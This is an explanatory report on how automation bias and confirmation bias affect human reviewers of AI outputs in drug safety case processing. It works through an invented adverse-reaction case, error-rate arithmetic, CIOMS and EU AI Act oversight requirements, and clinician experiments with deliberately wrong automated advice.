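# Automation bias and confirmation bias in human review of AI outputs in drug safety case processing

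## Case processing and the two ways a reviewer can go wrong

Pharmacovigilance, or drug safety monitoring, is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of the adverse effects of medicines. Much of it relies on individual case safety reports (ICSRs), structured records that each describe one patient's suspected adverse reaction. The information comes from doctors, pharmacists, patients, clinical studies and medical journals. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), write in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* that the agency's database receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand more directly from the public.

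Case processing is the work of turning incoming information into a finished report and submitting it to a regulator. It includes triage, data entry, quality review and medical assessment. The work is skilled and repetitive, and a limited number of people can do it, so companies and regulators have started to hand parts of it to artificial intelligence (AI), often with a person checking the result.

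The reviewer is there to catch the software's mistakes, but can accept a wrong output because a machine produced it, which is automation bias, or reject a correct one because it contradicts what the reviewer expected, which is confirmation bias. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report written by regulators, companies and academics under the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), warns about both. It also acknowledges that drug safety has little experience of testing people and AI as a team, so most of the evidence on the two biases has to come from other professions.

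### One report, from inbox to regulator

In an invented case, a pharmacist in Cork emails a drug company on Monday 1 June 2026 about a 71-year-old customer who started the company's blood pressure tablet in early May. After a week of dizziness, she passed out and spent two nights on a medical ward, where doctors found that her sodium was low. They stopped the tablet and she recovered. She also takes sertraline, an antidepressant.

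Someone must first decide whether this is a reportable case. A report needs at least an adverse event (or another reportable observation, such as an overdose), a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter, and the email has all four. The definitions come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and industry agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the current version as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since 18 March 2026. The American counterpart is the FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026).

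Software can do this sorting. It can also search for duplicates, since the hospital may have reported the same patient. According to CIOMS, some organisations have routinely used AI for this search since at least the 2010s. The reviewer sees a message labelled "valid case" and perhaps a list of likely duplicates. If the software wrongly discards a message as irrelevant, the reviewer never sees it unless someone checks the discarded messages.

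In the next step, extraction, the software copies the age, dates, medicines and symptoms from the email into the fields of the safety database. The reviewer sees a form that is already filled in, ideally with the source text beside it. If the software misses the low sodium, the reviewer sees the same empty field as if the pharmacist had never mentioned a result.

The reporter's words also have to become terms in MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for coding adverse events. "Passed out" might become "Loss of consciousness" or "Syncope", and the reviewer sees the proposed term next to the original phrase. As CIOMS points out, one phrase can have several acceptable terms, and it may be inappropriate to count a neighbouring term as an error. (Any AI error rate for coding therefore depends on how strictly someone has defined the right answer.)

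Seriousness is a matter of set criteria, and it is not the same as severity. An event is serious if it:

- results in death, or puts the patient at risk of death at the time;
- requires a hospital admission or prolongs one;
- leaves persistent or significant disability;
- is a birth defect;
- is medically important, meaning that it might jeopardise the patient or require treatment to prevent one of the outcomes above.

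A headache that is intense but passes by evening is severe and usually not serious. The Cork case is serious because the woman spent two nights on a ward, however well she felt. A classifier that relies heavily on the word "hospital" could still label the case "non-serious" if the report mentions only a ward, and the reviewer would see just one wrongly ticked box.

Expectedness is a separate judgment that depends on whether the product's reference safety information, in practice the regional or local label, already describes the reaction. If the label lists dizziness but not loss of consciousness, then loss of consciousness is unexpected. Under the ICH guideline, a company that is unsure should treat a reaction as unexpected, and even a listed reaction is unexpected if it is fatal, unless the label specifically mentions that it might be. An AI tool for this step would compare the coded terms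 with the label and show the reviewer a verdict, preferably with the relevant line.

Causality assessment, the judgement of how likely it is that the medicine caused the event in this patient, is much less clear-cut. In the Cork case, the timing fits and the woman recovered after she stopped the tablet, but sertraline can also lower sodium. Ball and Dal Pan describe this step as still relying mainly on expert judgement, and experts often disagree. If the software suggests "probable" and the reviewer thinks "possible", there may be no way to establish which is correct. The company has to treat the Cork event as a suspected reaction either way, because a spontaneous report counts as one for regulatory purposes even when the reporter gives no opinion on the cause. For events from studies, the causal judgement can affect whether the event must be reported.

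Software can also draft the narrative, a prose account of the case, from the structured fields. The reviewer sees a fluent paragraph that doesn't mention low sodium, because the form didn't. The form and the narrative agree, but their agreement is worthless as a check because a single extraction error caused both omissions. The company may write back to the pharmacist for missing details, such as the dose, before or after it transmits the report.

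The company must submit an expedited report as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after "day zero". If it takes 1 June as day zero, the Cork report is due by 16 June. In the EU, EMA's limits are 15 days for serious suspected reactions and 90 days for non-serious ones, so wrongly marking the case as non-serious would move the due date to 30 August. Under EMA's *EudraVigilance* rules for electronic reporting, the EU database accepts serious reactions from anywhere in the world but non-serious ones only from within the European Economic Area. If the woman had lived in Toronto, the same mistake would have kept her case out of the database.

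For clinical trial reports the limits are 7 and 15 days, and EMA emails each sender a monthly notification of how well it met them. A late report is therefore noticed within weeks, while a wrong output that a hurried reviewer accepted on day 14 may never be noticed. This gives a department under pressure a reason to save time on review.

Companies also differ in how much of the process a person checks. With a *human in the loop*, a person takes part in each decision, so the reviewer confirms or changes the seriousness box before the case moves on. With a *human on the loop*, the software decides by itself and a person monitors it, for instance by checking a sample of coded terms every week. CIOMS takes its definitions from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI and acknowledges that usage varies. In its view, coding may suit automation with minimal human intervention, but questions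 about the relationship between a drug and an event often need a human in the loop.

### Automation bias, confirmation bias and plain distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. The standard definition, by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, describes automated cues used as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring decisions, uses that definition and its division of the resulting mistakes into two types. A *commission error* means acting on a wrong output, as a reviewer does by signing off "non-serious" for the Cork case. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when nobody notices the low sodium because the form has no entry for it.

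The two errors need different remedies. A reviewer can avoid the commission error by comparing one box with one sentence of the email, but avoiding the omission error requires reading the whole email for anything missing from the form, which takes most of the time the software was supposed to save. CIOMS treats automation bias together with complacency, the drop in attention that occurs when people monitor a machine while other tasks compete for their time. Reviewers processing cases in the week before a deadline work in much the same conditions.

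Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief and to discount evidence against it. It can occur without any automation. A reviewer who has handled fifty reports of mild dizziness with this tablet may assume the fifty-first describes the same thing before reading it. The belief can also come from the reporter's tone, the label, or the first line of the email.

General distrust of algorithms is different from both automation bias and confirmation bias. People can under-rely on automation even when relying on it more would improve the result. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err. A distrustful reviewer discounts an output because it comes from software, whether the output is "serious" or "non-serious", and may recheck it even when it matches her own view. A reviewer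 with confirmation bias treats the output differently depending on whether it matches her view, accepting it if it does and scrutinizing it if it doesn't.

Both biases can appear in an audit log as a correct output that a reviewer changed to a wrong one, so a company cannot tell from a count of overrides which bias its reviewers have. It would need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the output, and an ordinary workflow, where the form is already filled in when the reviewer opens it, has no place to record that.

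Accepting the output of a tool that is nearly always right can be sensible, and is not necessarily bias. It becomes a problem when a reviewer's reliance on the tool no longer matches how reliable the tool is, or when someone who is supposed to check the output independently has stopped doing so.

### Where the biases agree and where they pull apart

The effects of automation bias and confirmation bias depend on whether the AI output is right and, separately, on whether it agrees with the reviewer's expectation. The two biases are therefore not opposite ends of a single scale from too much trust to too little, and a moderate level of trust is not enough to make someone a good reviewer.

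| | Output agrees with the expectation | Output disagrees with the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output right** | Both biases favour acceptance. The result is correct, though perhaps nobody checked it. | Automation bias favours acceptance, which is correct. Confirmation bias favours rejection, which is a wrongful override. |
| **AI output wrong** | Both biases favour acceptance. The error goes through. | Automation bias favours acceptance, and the error goes through. Confirmation bias favours rejection, which stops the error. |

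The Cork case can fall in any of the four cells. If the reviewer expects another harmless dizziness report and the software outputs "non-serious", the case is in the bottom left, and nothing prompts her to look again. If the software instead outputs "serious", the case is in the top right. The output is correct, but her fifty earlier cases lead her to doubt it. If she believes that fainting in older patients always ends in hospital, a "non-serious" output puts the case in the bottom right. She will probably override it and be correct, even if she stopped reading before the mention of the ward.

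In a yes-or-no field such as seriousness, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two is right. Automation bias does no damage when that is the software, and confirmation bias does none when it is the reviewer. Which of them costs more therefore depends on who tends to be right when the two disagree. If the software improves and the reviewer does not, more and more of the disagreements will be ones that the reviewer ought to lose, and confirmation bias becomes the more expensive habit. (MedDRA has a great many terms, so in coding both can be wrong, and an override may simply replace one wrong term with another.)

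The errors in the bottom left cell are the worrying ones, because the usual advice to be more sceptical of the machine hardly helps reviewers catch them. That advice changes what reviewers do when an output surprises them, but these errors look like what they expected.

Some evidence suggests that people do behave this way, though none of it comes from drug safety. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no general automation bias. Participants were instead more likely to follow an algorithm's negative verdict when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to take advice that matches existing beliefs *selective adherence*. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's own hiring study, 260 online participants saw either biased or unbiased algorithmic scores for job applicants.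 About 60% of those who saw the biased scores did not report noticing the bias when asked, and people with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss it. Participants did make more changes to the biased scores overall, so they were not simply accepting what the algorithm gave them. Prejudice about a group of people differs from a safety reviewer's beliefs about a tablet, and the size of the effect may not carry over at all. The problem has the same structure, though, because an error is more likely to survive when it fits what the person checking already believes.

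### When review lowers the number of errors

Whether a human check helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let *a* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Let *b* be the wrongful override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong.

Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, two groups of errors remain: those that the reviewer let through, *e* × (1 − *a*), and those that the reviewer created, (1 − *e*) × *b*. The sum is smaller than *e* only if

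*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*

The reviewer has to remove more errors than he or she adds. The two rates apply to groups of very different size because a decent AI tool produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones, so even a small *b* can add many errors.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases with one output each, the AI gets 5% of outputs wrong (*e*), and the reviewer catches 20% of those errors (*a*) and wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs (*b*). The AI makes 50 errors, of which the reviewer catches 10 and leaves 40. The reviewer also introduces 19 errors into the 950 correct outputs. The total after review is 59 errors, compared with 50 if the AI had worked alone. A reviewer can therefore add more errors than they remove without seeming careless, since this one wrongly changes only one correct output in fifty.

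| AI error rate *e* | Catch rate *a* | Override rate *b* | Errors, AI alone | Left after review | Added by reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 50 | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| 5% | 38% | 2% | 50 | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 50 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 10 | 0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

With *e* at 5% and *b* at 2%, the break-even catch rate is 38%. In the bottom row, where the AI error rate is 1%, even a reviewer who catches every mistake leaves the data worse than before, because there are only 10 errors to remove and the reviewer adds nearly 20. The formula gives a break-even catch rate of 198%. Once *b* reaches *e* / (1 − *e*), no catch rate is high enough to improve the data. For an AI that errs in 1% of cases, this happens at an override rate of just over 1%.

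The four cells show why a high catch rate is hard to reach. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong outputs agree with what the reviewer expected, and the reviewer catches none of them. Even if the reviewer catches all of the other 20, *a* is only 40%. At an override rate of 2%, the total comes to 49 errors per thousand cases, one fewer than with no review.

The three numbers are also not independent. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low prevalence effect), so *a* may well fall as the AI makes fewer errors. The value of *b* could rise or fall, because a reviewer who has learned to trust the tool will override it less, while one who feels obliged to find something may override it more.

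So far, the comparison has been between the reviewed process and the AI alone. Ball and Dal Pan instead say that the combined system should perform at least as well as the human-only system it replaces. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. If staff without AI would have made 80 errors in the same 1,000 cases, the reviewed process, with its 59, meets Ball and Dal Pan's standard, and a company could truthfully report an improvement over manual work even though its reviewers were making the AI's output worse. This alone does not justify dropping the review, because without people checking at least some outputs against the source, the company could not know *e* or notice when it changes.

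### Counting harm instead of errors

So far every error has counted the same, and in drug safety that is plainly false. CIOMS contrasts a missed duplicate in a very large database, which has little or no consequence for patients, with the late detection of a very serious safety problem when many people are taking the drug. It recommends setting the balance between types of AI error according to their relative costs. The same can be done for the reviewer's errors. If *M* is the harm from a wrong output that stands and *W* is the harm from a wrongful override, the condition for review to be worthwhile becomes

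*e* × *a* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *b* × *W*

In the earlier example, 1,000 cases had 59 errors after review. Suppose that all 50 of the AI's original errors are serious cases labeled "non-serious", each causing 10 units of harm, and that all 19 wrongful overrides are non-serious cases upgraded to serious, each causing 1 unit. The AI alone would cause 50 × 10 = 500 units of harm. Review corrects 10 of the AI's errors, so the total falls to 40 × 10 + 19 × 1 = 419 units. Review reduces harm here even though it increases the number of errors, and this holds whenever a missed serious case is more than 1.9 times as harmful as a needless upgrade.

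In the 1% row, a reviewer with a catch rate of only 20% removes 2 of the 10 errors and adds 19.8, so the break-even ratio is 9.9. At 10 to 1, before counting reviewers' salaries, review is slightly worthwhile even in this row, where it looked hopeless.

Needless upgrades add unnecessary reports, and Ball and Dal Pan warn that too many of these create noise that makes real safety signals harder to detect. But under the ICH guideline, a company that is unsure whether a reaction is expected should treat it as unexpected. A reviewer who follows this rule will mostly err by upgrading cases needlessly, which is the less harmful mistake.

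Weighting errors by harm can also show that review makes things worse. Suppose a cautious AI tool makes 50 errors, all needless upgrades, and a reviewer who has grown tired of them corrects 80% but also wrongly downgrades 19 serious cases. Review reduces the number of errors from 50 to 29, but at the same 10 to 1 weighting, it increases the harm from 50 units to 10 × 1 + 19 × 10 = 200. The Cork case, in which a reviewer who had seen fifty dizzy spells overrode a correct "serious" label, would be one of the 19.

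## What the CIOMS report and the EU AI Act ask of reviewers

A reviewer who overrides a correct "serious" label on the Cork case needs the opposite advice from one who approves a wrong "non-serious" label. The CIOMS report gives both pieces of advice in consecutive sentences of its chapter on human oversight.

CIOMS is a non-governmental organisation that the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded in 1949. It cannot make law, so its report is advice that regulators and companies may adopt or ignore. The working group behind the report first met in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. The group later rebuilt its draft around guiding principles, and a public consultation brought in more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations, according to an EMA official's presentation, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025). CIOMS published the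 report on 4 December 2025, according to its *Working Group XIV* page. The group chose principles because it expected detailed instructions to go out of date quickly, which may be why its advice on the two biases is so short.

### Challenge the output, but stay open to it

CIOMS wants drug safety staff to be "empowered to challenge the system's outputs based on their experience" and to avoid automation bias. It also wants them to know about confirmation bias and stay open to the possibility that an unexpected output is correct. It adds that a highly accurate system may need its own monitoring strategy because of the low prevalence effect.

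But a reviewer may need both pieces of advice at once. In the Cork case, the reviewer's experience is that dizzy spells with this tablet are harmless, but the software outputs "serious". Her experience gives her grounds to challenge the label, but it also produced the expectation she is supposed to treat as tentative. CIOMS does not explain how she can tell whether she is catching an error or making one, and the two probably feel similar to her.

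For some fields, the source document can provide the answer. The pharmacist's email mentions two nights on a medical ward, which meets the hospital criterion whatever the reviewer believed beforehand. A company could require the reviewer to point to the relevant words before accepting or changing a seriousness label. This takes time, and it does not work for causality, because no sentence in the email establishes whether the tablet or the sertraline lowered the woman's sodium. The reviewer has to rely on experience for that, so the two pieces of advice are hardest to reconcile for causality, which needs the most judgement.

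CIOMS also suggests that software could attach a confidence score to each output or pass difficult cases to a specialist. Either would give the reviewer a reason for doubt that doesn't come from her own expectations. How much this helps depends on whether the software's confidence is lower when its output is wrong, and CIOMS warns that generative AI can produce false outputs that are coherent and convincing.

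In the chapter on validation, CIOMS suggests that people who label test cases for an AI model preferably do so blind to the model, partly to avoid confirmation bias. A company could do something similar in routine work by having reviewers record their own judgement on a fraction of cases before they see the AI output. This would show where the reviewers and the model disagreed and which was right, but those cases would take as long as they did without AI.

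The consultation did not change the two sentences of advice, which are identical in the final report and the draft that CIOMS posted on 1 May 2025. In the surrounding text, the group completed an unfinished sentence on the low prevalence effect and added complex or ambiguous cases to the situations that call for manual steps. It also added that staff should learn where a system's known limitations may make human review necessary, and it limited its suggestion of simulated false outputs to training environments.

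### How much checking, and when to do less

CIOMS ties the amount of human monitoring to the potential impact of an undetected error. A company should consider the type of AI, how likely and how detectable its errors are, and how much the decision relies on its output compared with other information. Clinical trial cases, novel substances and public health emergencies count as high-risk contexts. A tool that proposes MedDRA terms for an old, familiar drug could therefore need less monitoring than one that judges seriousness for a new drug.

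CIOMS requires some human oversight "as a rule", but a company may leave people out of a process if it justifies this with a risk assessment and has other protections in place. CIOMS wants the company to consider manual steps that give a person full control of the final output when the AI performs worse than people, cases are complex or ambiguous, or the risk is unacceptably high.

This approach can become circular. CIOMS says risk should determine how much oversight a system gets, but it also allows a company to count existing oversight when rating the risk. A company could rate its seriousness tool as low-risk because a person checks every label, and then cut back the checking because of that rating. It can avoid this by first rating the tool as if nobody checked it, and then lowering the rating only as far as the reviewers' measured catch rate justifies. CIOMS would probably not object,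 since it acknowledges that human review "by itself does not guarantee full accuracy of outputs".

The report also allows for fewer checks over time. A company might begin by having people review a high percentage of outputs, and as its confidence grows, it can gradually reduce how often they check, how many outputs they check, or how thoroughly. CIOMS wants the company to base these reductions on indicators defined in advance and on experts' examination of sample outputs. If problems appear, the company increases the checks again. For example, if a classifier has missed serious cases, staff could review everything it labels "non-serious" until they understand why. A system needs monitoring even if it outperformed people in validation.

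A lot depends on which indicator the company picks. An easy one to collect is the share of outputs that reviewers change, but this is not the AI's error rate. In the notation of the previous section, it is

*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

Suppose 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 20% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs. They then change 29 outputs in 1,000 (10 real errors and 19 correct outputs), so the AI appears to be wrong 2.9% of the time. If reviewers come to trust the tool, and their catch rate falls to 10% and their wrongful override rate to 0.5%, they change only about 10 outputs in 1,000. The AI still makes 50 errors, but its apparent error rate drops to 1%, which seems to give the company a reason to cut the checks even though its reviewers have become less attentive.

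Experts who check samples can prevent this if they compare each output with the source and don't start from the first reviewer's verdict. CIOMS does not specify these conditions in its passage on reducing checks.

### What Article 14 covers

The EU's AI Act turns awareness of automation bias into a legal matter, though only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It must also supply the system to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a way that enables the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

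- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it.

The clause on automation bias applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions made by people. A tool that proposes a seriousness label for a reviewer to confirm would fit that description.

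Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system's output, but it does not mention the risk that they will reject a correct one. Some of its other clauses help indirectly, because reviewers who understand a system's abilities and interpret its output properly should make fewer wrongful overrides. A provider could still meet every requirement on the list while reviewers changed 2% of correct outputs to wrong ones, and the article would not require anyone to count these errors.

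The imbalance is understandable, because oversight under the article is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a person who cannot overrule a harmful output offers no protection against it. In drug safety, though, a wrongful override can itself cause harm.

Requiring awareness is also weaker than requiring a procedure. For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. An inspector can check whether two people did so, but can hardly check whether a reviewer "remained aware" of a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss how difficult the awareness requirement is to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the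 bias. In case processing, a software vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the drug company decides how many cases a reviewer must finish before the 15-day limit. Providers may identify measures for the deployer to carry out, which could in principle include a workload limit, but Article 14 does not require one.

### Whether and when the Act applies

Many drug safety tools may fall outside Article 14. The Act has four risk categories, and CIOMS gives AI-based medical devices and staff recruitment systems as examples of high-risk uses. Software that copies an email into a safety database resembles neither. A tool that helps a doctor diagnose an adverse reaction might count as a medical device, even if it uses much of the same technology. Classification therefore depends more on a tool's intended use than on the general importance of drug safety. CIOMS expects companies to need a careful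 case-by-case assessment, with legal advice where appropriate.

EMA uses different categories from the Act: "high patient risk", where AI affects patient safety, and "high regulatory impact", where AI substantially affects a regulator's decisions. A tool could have a high regulatory impact without being high-risk under the Act. A company also has to meet the ordinary drug safety rules however it classifies its software, so a serious case that an AI tool wrongly marks as non-serious must still be reported within 15 days.

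The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

As CIOMS describes it, the Act also requires organisations to ensure that staff who operate or use AI systems have sufficient AI literacy. CIOMS does not limit this duty to high-risk systems, so it could cover the ordinary case processor whom Article 14 does not. The CIOMS report predates the Digital Omnibus, so a company should take the current wording of the duty from the amended Act. CIOMS recommends that training cover how the system works and how to evaluate its output critically, as well as which buttons to press.

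### American guidance and the joint principles

The FDA bases oversight on the risk of the AI model. Its January 2025 draft guidance covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. As CIOMS summarises it, a company first defines the question and how it will use the model. It then rates the model's influence (how much its output contributes compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. The risk rises with either.

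Automation bias can make such a rating wrong. A company's documents may describe a seriousness label as having limited influence because the reviewer is expected to read the original email too. If she has stopped reading the emails, her decision depends almost entirely on the label, and the model is riskier than documented.

In January 2026, EMA and the FDA jointly issued guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite them in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* to support a framework that connects the technology with people and organisational policies. Wu and colleagues, who work at the FDA, still list the 2025 guidance as a draft.

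### The case for keeping a person in the loop

Everyone so far assumes that a human reviewer makes AI safer. Ball and Dal Pan made the case for this in 2022, mainly from the performance of the algorithms of the time. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are right) and recall (the share of relevant items that the software finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

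A perfect system scores 1.0, and Ball and Dal Pan thought full automation would require a score close to that. Published results for case processing ranged from 0.36, for finding the sentences that describe the adverse event, to 0.91, for identifying the reporter's occupation. A tool for categorising seriousness scored between 0.76 and 0.79.

In a set of 1,000 cases of which 300 are serious, a yes-or-no seriousness classifier with precision and recall of 0.78 would miss 66 serious cases and wrongly flag 66 others, an error rate of 13.2%. If reviewers wrongly changed 2% of the correct labels, they would need to catch only about 13% of the classifier's errors to offset their own, so even a fairly inattentive reviewer would improve on its output.

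Ball and Dal Pan showed that the algorithms made too many mistakes to work alone. This argument for human review weakens as the software improves and leaves fewer errors to catch. They gave no figures for how many of the mistakes reviewers catch or how many new ones reviewers introduce. They cited experience in aviation, which suggests that automation leads to fewer errors and is better accepted when it supports human experts than when it replaces them, but pilots and case processors do very different work.

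Ball and Dal Pan recognize that adding a human reviewer is not enough, and they list quality assurance for human-AI systems among the unsolved problems. Their example is an algorithm that sets aside reports with too little information for a causality assessment. A very cautious threshold discards no useful reports but leaves experts many useless ones to read. A looser threshold saves more time but loses some useful reports. Experts could check a random sample of the discarded reports, but a sample small enough to still save time would probably miss some of the useful ones. Ball and Dal Pan suggest looking harder at reports close to the threshold, or running a separate rule-based program to pick out critical events such as anaphylaxis, and they leave the best approach to further research.

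They also say that a system might be ready to work without review when experts find no obvious pattern in its errors and the errors resemble ordinary disagreements among experts. This test is demanding but sensible, because a pattern means that the same kind of case repeatedly goes wrong.

Four years later, Wu and colleagues, including Ball, asked whether large language models had overturned the 2022 conclusion. They concluded that the models had not brought full automation, and that the future would likely combine people, large models, small specialised models and fixed rules, with final decisions under human oversight.

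Wu and colleagues' argument depends on whether a task is "computable", meaning that people can define its inputs and outputs, specify its steps precisely enough to trace them, and judge the result by reliable criteria. Checking whether a report has its four minimum elements easily meets this definition, and finding duplicates nearly does. Causality assessment does not, because nobody has yet written down how experts do it in a form that a computer could follow. Wu and colleagues treat computability as a property of the task, so a more powerful model would not remove the difficulty by itself. They accept that the boundary may move as models and evaluation methods improve.

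Wu and colleagues also report a pilot study on extracting safety concepts from case narratives, using about 800 annotated FDA reports and a set of vaccine reports. BioBERT, a small model they trained for the task, scored an F1 of 0.54 on the FDA reports and 0.53 on the vaccine reports. Llama-4, a large general model given instructions but no task-specific training, scored 0.42 and 0.31. The scoring was strict because it depended on getting the exact boundaries of each phrase right, and they offer the result as an illustration, not a definitive comparison. It is weak evidence about what newer or better-prepared large models can do, but it is a reason to keep checking extracted data.

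Part of their case for human control doesn't depend on error rates. They argue that people have to be persuaded that a safety assessment is trustworthy, and that for now only people can judge that. This is a good reason to make someone accountable for the decision, but it doesn't show that this person will notice a wrong output, since a reviewer can be accountable for a case she approved without reading. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter raise this doubt about clinicians in the title of a 2024 article, *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*, which CIOMS cites where it recommends measures against automation bias.

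Wu and colleagues want companies to test how AI outputs affect reviewers' decisions, and to decide explicitly how to handle disagreements between the AI and reviewers, a question CIOMS left open. Their own evidence from drug safety shows why this is difficult. In a pilot study of a single case series, a language model was too confident in ambiguous cases, accepting reports as suitable for a causality assessment when human reviewers thought they were not. But Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which human adjudicators fully agreed on such yes-or-no classifications in only about 61% of cases, so a disagreement with one reviewer is poor evidence that the software is wrong. If reviewers always make the final decision, their wrongful overrides will stand unless somebody checks the outputs they changed as well as the ones they accepted.

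## Experiments in which clinicians followed wrong automated advice

The guidance relies on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes but gives no figure for how many they catch. The experiments that come closest to measuring this tested medical students and doctors, not drug safety staff. In most of them, researchers deliberately gave participants wrong advice and counted how often participants followed it.

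### Missing alerts and false alerts in prescribing

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied the prevention of medication errors, a task close to drug safety. They asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated hospital system. For each patient, the students received a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

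Each student worked through three scenarios with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none. A correct alert warned about the dangerous medicine. In the scenarios with incorrect alerts, the software did not warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check them against a drug reference. The students could open the reference from the alert.

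| Share of scenarios in which students... | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students missed about half of the dangerous medicines without alerts and more than three quarters when the software failed to warn them. The misses with the faulty software were omission errors. The false alerts led to commission errors, with students leaving out a needed medicine in almost two thirds of scenarios.

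The missing alert may not account for the whole increase in omission errors. The faulty software always gave a false alert in the same scenario, so students who had just dealt with the false alert may have thought they had found the problem. In the scenarios without alerts, the researchers also told students that nothing was checking for errors and advised them to use the drug reference.

The students rejected 35.7% of the false alerts (their catch rate, *a*) and 8.3% of the correct ones (their wrongful override rate, *b*). Under the condition *e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*, their review produces fewer errors than obeying every alert only if *e*, the share of alerts that are false, is above about 19%. This rough estimate treats prescribing a dangerous medicine and leaving out a safe one as equally bad. If prescribing a dangerous medicine is worse, the threshold is higher.

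For dangerous medicines, the students would do better with the software than without it unless it failed in more than about 59% of scenarios. For safe medicines, the software's small advantage, which was not statistically significant, disappears once about 4% of scenarios contain a false alert. All of these thresholds assume that people behave the same way however often the software fails. That is doubtful, because Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which more accurate automation increased automation bias.

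Lyell and colleagues also expected harder scenarios to make the bias worse. The simple scenarios contained six pieces of information and three medicines, while the complex ones contained seventeen pieces of information and eight medicines. In some of the simple scenarios, the software interrupted the students with a dose calculation. Neither complexity nor interruptions had a significant effect on automation bias. But students without alerts missed about as many dangerous medicines in the complex scenarios as in the simple ones, so the complex ones may not have been hard enough to test the idea. The half-finished orders on the screen may also have helped students resume their work after an interruption.

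Students had to give a reason whenever they overrode an alert. When the alert was correct, they commonly mentioned the condition the medicine was for or said the patient took it regularly. When it was false, they commonly said there was no real contraindication, and many referred to the drug reference. The reasons overlapped, but they suggest that a company could learn more from the reasons for overrides than from a count of them, since a reviewer who cites the source has probably looked at it.

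The students were 24 years old on average, only seven had any training in electronic prescribing, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Lyell and colleagues therefore do not claim that the students' error rates would apply in a hospital or to experienced prescribers.

### What happens when the clinicians are experts

Radiologists have far more practice at their task than these students had at prescribing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other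 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong category more often than the right one. These figures don't include ratings made without advice, so some of the gap between the results with right and wrong advice may come from correct suggestions improving the ratings.

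A simulated AI lets researchers decide when the advice is wrong, which they cannot do with a real product. Dratsch and colleagues could therefore show that a wrong suggestion can mislead even a specialist looking at the image, but not measure how often this happens in practice. As Sánchez points out, the simulated AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients.

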